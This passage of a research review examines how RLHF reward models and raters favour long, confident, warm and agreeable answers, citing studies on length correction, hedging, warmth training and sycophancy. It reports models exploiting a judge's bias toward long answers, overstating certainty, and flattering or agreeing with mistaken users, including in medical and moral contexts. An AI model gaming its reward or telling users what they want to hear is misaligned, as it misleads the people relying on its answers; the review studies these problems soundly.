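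Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learned the relationship between length and reward during training. A small network predicts the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The reward model then trains to predict the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and the two alternate every eight steps. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would penalize the longest answers too much.

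Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on labels in which the longer answer won 58% of the time. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where the longer answer won | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | How often it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
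| Separate length score, as in *ODIN* | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Learned curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

The uncorrected model picked the longer answer more often than the raters did, and correcting it with the learned curve brought its rate close to theirs. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the corrected model made more mistakes where raters had preferred the longer answer and fewer where they had preferred the shorter one. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer any of the four.

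### Length in public rankings

Researchers often judge the resulting models with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that also favors longer answers. It gives a model 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise but complete.

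Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(m + φ · tanh(d/s) + g)

Here σ is the logistic function, m is the difference in quality between the two models, and g adjusts for how hard each instruction is. The difference in length between their answers is d, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, adding 500 words to a long answer has less effect than adding them to a short one. The researchers estimate φ, the judge's response to length, separately for each model. They then set d to zero and calculate how often the model would have won with answers as long as the baseline's.

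With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 51.6% with the detailed prompt and 41.9% with the concise one. Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since concise answers can leave out something useful. A 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places on the leaderboard, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and climbed five. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that they had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

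The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was only borderline significant. This suggests that the AI judge overvalued length compared with people. But Arena's voters have their own biases, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, so the closer match doesn't suggest that the corrected ranking measures quality alone.

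A developer could exploit a correction like this by shortening answers wherever the model was doing badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how much the regression can attribute to length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the data contain almost no comparisons at equal length, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

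Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes and calls it style control. Its researchers add differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model that produces the ranking, then compare language models as if their answers matched on these features. When Huang and colleagues ranked language models with length-corrected reward models, their rankings usually agreed better with a length-adjusted Arena ranking than with the ordinary one.

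These adjustments can make the corrections described above look better than they are. Huang et al. and Zhao et al. both report higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. But if longer answers win because they contain more, the benchmark may remove credit for that content, just as the corrected reward model did.

### When length carries content

Two examples from Singhal and colleagues show why length is hard to judge without reading the answers. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before RLHF. After RLHF it gave seven, adding that a fall could hurt and concluding that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The extra length made the answer worse. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before RLHF. After RLHF it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails,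 and explained why a magnet wouldn't separate the other mixtures. A correction for length would lower the scores of both longer answers.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because short refusals are often harmless. Short answers can also earn undeserved reward. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained to write summaries consistent with their source wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. Leaving out a detail such as a casualty figure avoids the risk of getting it wrong, but makes the summary less informative.

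In mathematics, researchers can check whether a correction for length bias helps, because the final answer is right or wrong. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that reward models that score each step of a solution favoured wordier steps even when the reasoning was the same. They then had reward models with different corrections choose the best of 16 solutions to each of 500 problems.

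| Correction | Correct final answers | Average length of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 |
| Fixed penalty | 44.8% | 495 |
| Product of experts | 45.8% | 436 |
| Curve subtraction | 39.0% | 591 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 49.2% | 313 |

Zheng and colleagues' method combines a fixed penalty with a second model that estimates the bias. The solutions it selected were both shorter and more often correct, so at least some of the credit for length was undeserved. Curve subtraction made the selections worse. It assumes that length and quality are unrelated, but the researchers point out that very short steps often contain no valid reasoning, so it may have removed credit that longer steps deserved. However, Huang and colleagues designed curve subtraction for whole answers rather than single steps, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

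As with the warning about bleach, the right length depends on the question, so one response is to adjust how much length counts for each prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, an additional component analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. In the mathematics test, the method chose longer solutions than the uncorrected reward model, with an average length of 595, and got 43.0% right. This was a poor test of the idea, because the prompts were all mathematics problems and probably called for answers of similar length.

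Weighting length by prompt still requires someone to decide how long the answer to each prompt should be. Zhao and colleagues note that users sometimes indicate this by asking for more detail. For other prompts, a developer could ask people who know the subject which facts an answer must contain, and credit longer answers for including those facts instead of for their length.

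## Confident, courteous and sincere-sounding answers

Tone is harder to measure than length, because somebody has to judge how confident, polite or warm an answer sounds. It is also harder to change without changing the content. A model told to sound unsure may leave out facts it would otherwise have given, and raters who prefer the confident version may be responding to those facts. Even so, there is good evidence that raters miss more errors when an answer sounds confident. The evidence about courtesy is much weaker, and most studies of warmth measure how people feel about an answer, not which of two answers they would choose.

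### Mistakes that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked how well raters' scores reflect the mistakes in an answer. They used prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of online workers scored the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

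The workers also had trouble judging one kind of error at a time. The researchers included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt, which made them off topic but no less true. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge its details.

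In a second experiment, the researchers changed the tone of the answers with instructions that the workers couldn't see. They told the models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". In two other versions, they asked for short, simple words or for long words and technical terms. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, and separate groups of workers scored their quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves, because the instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

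| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported about one factual error for every eleven the researchers found in the assertive answers, compared with more than one for every two in the cautious answers. According to the workers' marks, the assertive answers were the most accurate of the five groups and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones.

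That last comparison is uncertain, because the researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 wrong answers out of 48 and 14 out of 57, so the assertive answers may not have been less accurate. But there is no sign that they were more accurate, and workers still reported a third as many errors in them. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors workers reported.

The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Workers with so little time may be tempted to trust a confident tone instead of looking something up.

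The effect of tone on the overall scores is less clear. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, but the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When one model was asked for a sloe gin recipe under the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and outlined how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, it listed ingredients and steps. Anyone who wanted the recipe would have good reason to prefer the second answer. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive because it is good.

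The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the two companies' models differed in many ways besides their final training.

### Reward models and stated confidence

If raters miss errors in confident answers, reward models trained on their labels may learn to favour confidence itself. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding a confidence score out of 10 to two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other. Reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer had lost its original comparison.

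Only the number differed, so it must have caused the preference, but why the reward models had this preference is less certain. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack answers with confidence scores, so the models can't have learned it directly from raters' choices. The models may have extended a preference for direct answers to a new format, or treated "9" as a grade for the answer's quality.

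Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used ordinary words instead. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on questions with known answers. One version of each answer began "The answer is", and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argued that a good reward model should rank the four combinations in this order:

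correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The preference for certainty persists in some of the best recent reward models. All five models tested significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with a hedge. When the researchers added the hedge to correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

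The hedge contained no information in these tests because the researchers added it to right and wrong answers alike. In normal use, it can be informative. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it answers directly and 60% of the time when it writes "I think". A reader can use that difference to decide which answers to check. If the reward model always scores the direct version higher, training will tend to remove "I think", and the reader will no longer be able to tell the less reliable answers from the rest.

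Fein and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour high confidence more when they can identify the right answer. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They measured the correlation between that preference and whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and close to zero for the oldest. Most of the reward models therefore tracked when confidence was appropriate, but only weakly.

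There is good evidence that reward models favour certainty and that raters overlook errors in assertive text. The evidence that the raters' behaviour causes the reward models' preference is weaker. Movva and colleagues found that labels in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena count against uncertain or cautious answers, but some of those answers were also unhelpful. Wu's experiment with randomly reversed labels showed that a reward model can favour longer answers without learning this from raters, and the same could be true of confident answers.

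It is also unclear how much this preference harms the trained policy. Leng and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF gave themselves high confidence scores more often than the models they started from. They also write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, so that stated confidence matched accuracy less closely. Their results for Llama3-8B don't support this, because its calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. One reason may be that the model became more accurate, since a model that always claims to be 90% sure becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. On one set of math problems that it solved step by step, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

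Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the winning answer and low confidence on the losing one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward that the policy receives:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence line removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. In the invented example below, m is 1.0.

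| Score without the confidence line | Adjusted reward if the model states 9 out of 10 | Adjusted reward if it states 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.76 |

Confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. On a test of common-sense questions, this cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 under ordinary RLHF to 0.05 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

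The correction uses the reward model's score instead of a fact check, so it needs no answer key. But if the reward model overrates a long wrong answer, the policy gets even more reward for sounding sure of it. The adjustment is also proportional to s, so the reward is always highest at a stated confidence of 0 or 10, even when the model has a 70% chance of being right. The formula therefore doesn't reward accurate probabilities, although it improved calibration in these tests.

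### Courtesy

The label data offer little evidence that raters generally reward politeness. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for simple features that distinguish chosen from rejected answers in HH-RLHF. Being chosen had almost no correlation with the number of politeness markers (−0.007) or with how positive the text sounded (0.017).

One comparison in the dataset shows why a positive tone might not help on average. A user writes that they feel much better when they get drunk. The losing reply begins, "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake". The winning reply suggests that the user may be drinking to cope with stress, and recommends slow breathing or mindfulness instead. The losing reply cheerfully endorses heavy drinking, but the same warmth would be welcome in a reply to someone who had just stopped drinking.

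Effects like these can cancel out. Suppose the user is upset in a fifth of conversations, and polite answers win 70% of comparisons there but 45% in the rest, where courtesies delay the answer. Polite answers then win half of all comparisons (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50), so politeness has no overall correlation with being chosen. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could still learn to favour courtesy when the user is upset and penalise it otherwise.

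The method may also have hidden an effect. HH-RLHF stores each answer with the whole conversation before it, and Oprea and Bâra seem to have scored the whole conversation. The text lengths they report suggest this, averaging 956 characters for chosen texts and 940 for rejected ones. Their refusal detector also flagged almost three quarters of the texts on both sides, which seems too many for final replies alone. If so, polite phrases from the shared turns would count equally for the chosen and rejected answers.

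Polite phrases earlier in a conversation can lower the measured correlation between politeness and being chosen, even if raters' behavior doesn't change. Suppose that in 4 of every 100 pairs, only one answer contains a polite phrase, and that this answer wins 60% of the time. If no other answer contains such a phrase, the correlation is about 0.03. If both texts in another 50 pairs contain a polite phrase because somebody wrote "thank you" earlier, the correlation falls to about 0.008. Oprea and Bâra also don't define their politeness markers, so it is hard to know what they counted.

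Two other datasets provide similar evidence. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment and examined which differences between answers were associated with correct predictions on new pairs. Politeness, scored by an automatic classifier, had an average contribution of 0.05 in PRISM, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity. In Community Alignment the figures were 0.07 and 0.20. These associations show how politeness relates to a reward model's accuracy, not whether raters like it. But if raters strongly rewarded politeness everywhere, it would probably have contributed more.

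None of these analyses changed an answer's politeness while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could test its effect directly by writing polite and blunt versions of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, then having raters compare every pair. If the polite wrong answer beat the blunt correct one more often than the blunt wrong answer did, courtesy would be misleading raters. Running the test separately on factual questions, complaints and personal troubles would show whether politeness has opposite effects that cancel out in the average.

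### Sounding sincere and being honest

Sounding sincere doesn't make an answer honest, and studies of warmth and empathy mostly measure only how sincere or caring a text sounds.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. People wrote 50 of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other 50. The researchers randomly told participants that the advice came from a person or from an AI, or told them nothing about its source, and these labels were often false. Participants then scored each text from 1 to 5 on four statements.

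The largest difference was in cognitive empathy, measured with the statement that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". GPT-4's texts averaged 4.08 and the human texts 3.56, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations. GPT-4 also scored higher for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58) and for seeming motivated to engage empathetically. Its cognitive empathy scores were higher under all three labels, and in a second experiment with 500 people the gap was 0.68 standard deviations.

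The label did have some effect in the second experiment, where the researchers displayed it on every page. Participants rated advice labelled as AI-generated lower for overall quality and for emotional empathy, meaning seeming to have felt or lived through something similar.

Participants rated GPT-4's texts about as highly as the human texts for emotional empathy, meaning that they seemed to come from someone with similar emotions or experiences. The researchers had chosen texts that GPT-4 wrote under instructions to seem human. GPT-4 had never been through a breakup, so if a sincere tone suggested that it had, the impression was false. Raters who rewarded that impression would be training a model to create it.

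Festor and colleagues conclude that perceptions of empathy depend more on language than on beliefs about authorship. Their experiments provide better evidence about the effect of those beliefs than about the effect of language, because they varied the authorship label at random but didn't vary the language while keeping the advice the same. GPT-4 may have described the friend's feelings more accurately, in which case it deserved the higher score. The comparisons between GPT-4 and the ethicist Appiah have the same problem.

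An experiment that set warmth directly found smaller effects. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked with a chatbot instructed to show low, medium or high warmth and low, medium or high competence, and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Rise from lowest to highest warmth | Rise from lowest to highest competence |
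|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Usefulness | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Human-likeness | 1.3 | No significant effect |

People evidently didn't mistake a friendly chatbot for a competent one. But the instructions covered a wide range of competence, whereas two answers in a preference dataset are often about equally competent, so warmth might decide which one people prefer. The effect of warmth didn't depend significantly on competence, so a friendlier manner may have helped poor answers about as much as good ones. Kadambi and colleagues' analysis gives little support to the claim in their abstract that personal topics amplified these effects. Topic explained little extra variation, and no difference between individual topics remained significant after statistical correction.

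Warmth may therefore bias preference labels, though these experiments don't show that it does. Participants rated single texts or short conversations and never had to choose between two answers, such as a warm answer containing a mistake and a cold one correcting it.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that a preference for warmth can change the content of answers as well as their tone. Changes to content can do more harm. The researchers rewrote the AI replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with checkable answers.

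| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Across the tests, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The researchers' abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions. The gap was larger when the user mentioned feeling sad: the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher when the user added nothing personal. The gap also grew when the user stated a false belief, and agreeing with such a belief is a form of sycophancy.

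The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Four of the five did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't just become less capable. The researchers also trained two of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the additional training. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

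The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, includes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax. A warm model might instead begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". The friendly opening replaces the correction, and someone having a heart attack could lose time they need to call for help.

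These experiments involved no raters or reward models, so they don't measure how often people prefer warm answers. They show what a policy could learn if people did prefer them. RLHF might do less damage than this training because it can reward accuracy at the same time, or more damage if raters favour warm replies that avoid an unwelcome fact. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may separate tone from content better.

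The result also shows a limit of counterfactual pairs. The researchers tried to change only the tone of the training examples, but the models trained on them also became less accurate. A developer could use carefully matched pairs to show that raters like warmth for its own sake, decide that this is a harmless matter of taste, and still train a model that gives worse medical advice.

### When tone should count

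A good answer is confident when the evidence justifies it. If a parent asks whether a toddler who has swallowed a button battery can wait until morning, the answer should be an unqualified no, with an instruction to get emergency care immediately, because a hedge could lead to a fatal delay. If the same parent asks what is causing a faint rash, a confident diagnosis from a short description would be misleading, even if it happened to be correct. Raters would be right to reward certainty about the battery and penalise it about the rash.

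Labelers can't easily judge from one pair of answers whether a model's hedges are informative, because calibration is a property of many answers together. A statement that something is 60% likely isn't wrong just because the thing didn't happen. To find out, a developer has to collect many hedged statements and compare them with the facts. Preference labels are poorly suited to this, and questions with known answers are much better.

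Courtesy and warmth can themselves improve an answer, as in a condolence message. Warmth makes an answer worse when it replaces information the reader needs or implies an experience the model never had. A developer could therefore check answers for accuracy first, then let raters choose by tone only among those that pass.

Asking raters to look for errors before scoring an answer may help a little. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when the same people had just completed the error checklist. But those scores could reflect only the errors that people had noticed, and they noticed very few in assertive answers. People who know the subject or have a reliable answer key should therefore check the facts, and they should see the claims without the confident prose around them.

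## Agreement and flattery

An answer can also please users by agreeing with them, whatever its tone. Agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim needs correcting or qualifying, not when the user is right or is describing a taste or experience that nobody else can correct. Most of the best-known evidence that raters teach models to be sycophantic doesn't separate these cases. A study from October 2026 does, and it supports a narrower conclusion.

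### Matching the user's beliefs

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five AI assistants gave way to users easily. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference dataset HH-RLHF.

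"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by human raters. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen labels, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

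The regression gives each feature a single weight for all conversations, so the weight on matching the user's beliefs averages over users who were right and users who were wrong. The feature also covers matching the user's preferences. If someone mentions not eating meat, raters should choose a vegetarian recipe.

A second experiment tested only cases where the user was wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each one, then used a reward model to pick the most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the chosen answers higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, perhaps because the correction gave no details. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

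People who judged the same pairs without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes can't be explained by their enjoying being agreed with. The false answers presumably persuaded them.

Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model produced fewer answers that repeated a user's mistakes, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced more. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the reward model chose less sycophantic answers. It could evidently recognise sycophancy to some extent, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect this.

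### Advice that takes the user's side

Much flattery involves no checkable claim. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, protecting the user's self-image by affirming it or avoiding any challenge to it. They had GPT-4o mark three such behaviours in four preference datasets, using pooled advice questions from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

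| Behaviour | Advice: chosen answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: chosen answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Gives indirect guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's premise | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. The gap between models and people was much larger on open-ended advice questions, where 11 models validated the user in 72% of their answers on average, while people did so in 22% of theirs. Some of that validation is harmless, for example when the user is a new mother who says she is nervous about making friends.

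A stricter test used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had clearly sided with one party in each conflict. The researchers gave each model the original post and a version retold by the other party. On average, models told both parties they weren't in the wrong in 48% of conflicts, and in each of those, at least one of the two verdicts was probably undeserved.

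People tend to trust advice that sides with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them at fault, then read an AI answer that either defended or criticised them. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the supportive AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflict with it also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

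These ratings show a preference for support over condemnation, which isn't quite a preference for flattery over honesty. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right, and the critical chatbot would have misjudged them.

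People may prefer moderately supportive replies to critical or glorifying ones. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to conflicts at five levels of support, from critical to glorifying. Trust and perceived competence rose with support up to a point and then fell. People comparing replies at two of these levels can therefore favour the more supportive one even if they would distrust outright flattery.

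### Separating deserved from undeserved agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user was right before counting agreement as sycophantic. Their grader, a language model, finds each claim the user made and gives it one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates how the answer treats the claim, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

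An answer shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction, even if it doesn't endorse the claim. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply treats a settled question as open by calling the science "complex and still debated". If an answer strongly challenges a valid claim, the grader records inappropriate pushback instead.

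The grader's verdicts matched the majority view among three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. In all 24 disagreements, the grader found inappropriate agreement and the majority didn't, so its overall rates are probably too high.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They kept the examples in which the user made at least one claim, leaving 41,783 graded instances. Community Alignment's raters chose among four answers, so the researchers paired each chosen answer with the three others. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column is calculated from the others.

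| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | How often the more agreeable answer won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in two of the datasets. The researchers call the preference weak, and the gaps are small when ties are counted, but training can amplify a preference of this size. Whether that would be bad depends on how often the users were right.

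| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets rightly favoured agreement with valid claims. The datasets differed most on invalid moral claims, such as a one-sided account of someone else's behaviour. Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

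One likely reason is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so a voter who makes a bad moral argument also decides whether a reply correcting it wins. Community Alignment recruited people for a project about values, which may have encouraged them to judge more carefully. The prompts and answers also differed between the datasets, so the contrast can't be attributed to the voters alone. Some of the contrast may be due to chance, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, sampling error could move an Arena gap by about 13 points in either direction.

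The preference for agreement was also generally stronger when users seemed defensive or had signalled that they wanted validation. When Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points.

### Why the simple explanation survives in part

Raters mostly don't reward agreement about equally when the user is right and when the user is wrong, which suggests that they don't simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't uniformly teach flattery, but their counts also show that raters do little to discourage it.

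In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the chosen answer showed inappropriate agreement, and in 8.8% only the rejected answer did. When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, voters therefore chose it about 55% of the time, compared with 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters who reliably penalised sycophancy would choose such answers much less than half the time.

Arena's voters were harsher on the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When exactly one answer did this, that answer lost about 74% of the time. A model trained on these votes would learn to avoid unnecessary disagreement but not unnecessary agreement.

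The preference for agreeable answers may be stronger than measured, because random errors by the grader would pull the gaps towards zero. When the researchers tried two other language models as graders, any two of the three gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable in 54% to 61% of pairs. The overall gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders. Agreeable answers may also be longer or better written, which could explain some of the preference. Comparing answers rewritten to differ only in agreement would help to rule this out.

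### Learning to agree from correct labels

A model could become sycophantic even if raters never made a mistake. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations, and raters always choose agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. Agreeing answers then win 80% of all comparisons.

If one user in five is wrong and raters always prefer the accurate answer, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones can only learn that agreement usually wins, so it will score agreeing answers about 1.39 higher (the natural logarithm of 80/20), even when the user is wrong. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.2, the optimal policy would agree about 99.9% of the time, up from half the time before training.

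A reward model that recognised the false claims could learn to reward accuracy instead of agreement. Agreement would then be spurious in Lamparth and colleagues' sense, because it would not improve an estimate of quality once accuracy was known. The danger of rewarding agreement is therefore greatest on subjects the reward model knows least about, where users are also least likely to notice a mistake.

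Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how many claims in a dataset are valid, then reweighting the dataset before training. In the example, if conversations with false claims had four times as much weight, agreement would be preferred exactly half the time. The reward model still couldn't identify the false claims, but it would no longer favour agreement by default. The researchers examined the labels without training a reward model on them, so they don't show how often this kind of overgeneralisation happens.

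### Sycophancy before preference training

Some of the agreement and flattery attributed to preference labels may instead come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

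Before preference training, these models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, each model's sycophancy score on every test was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise was in how often Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%.

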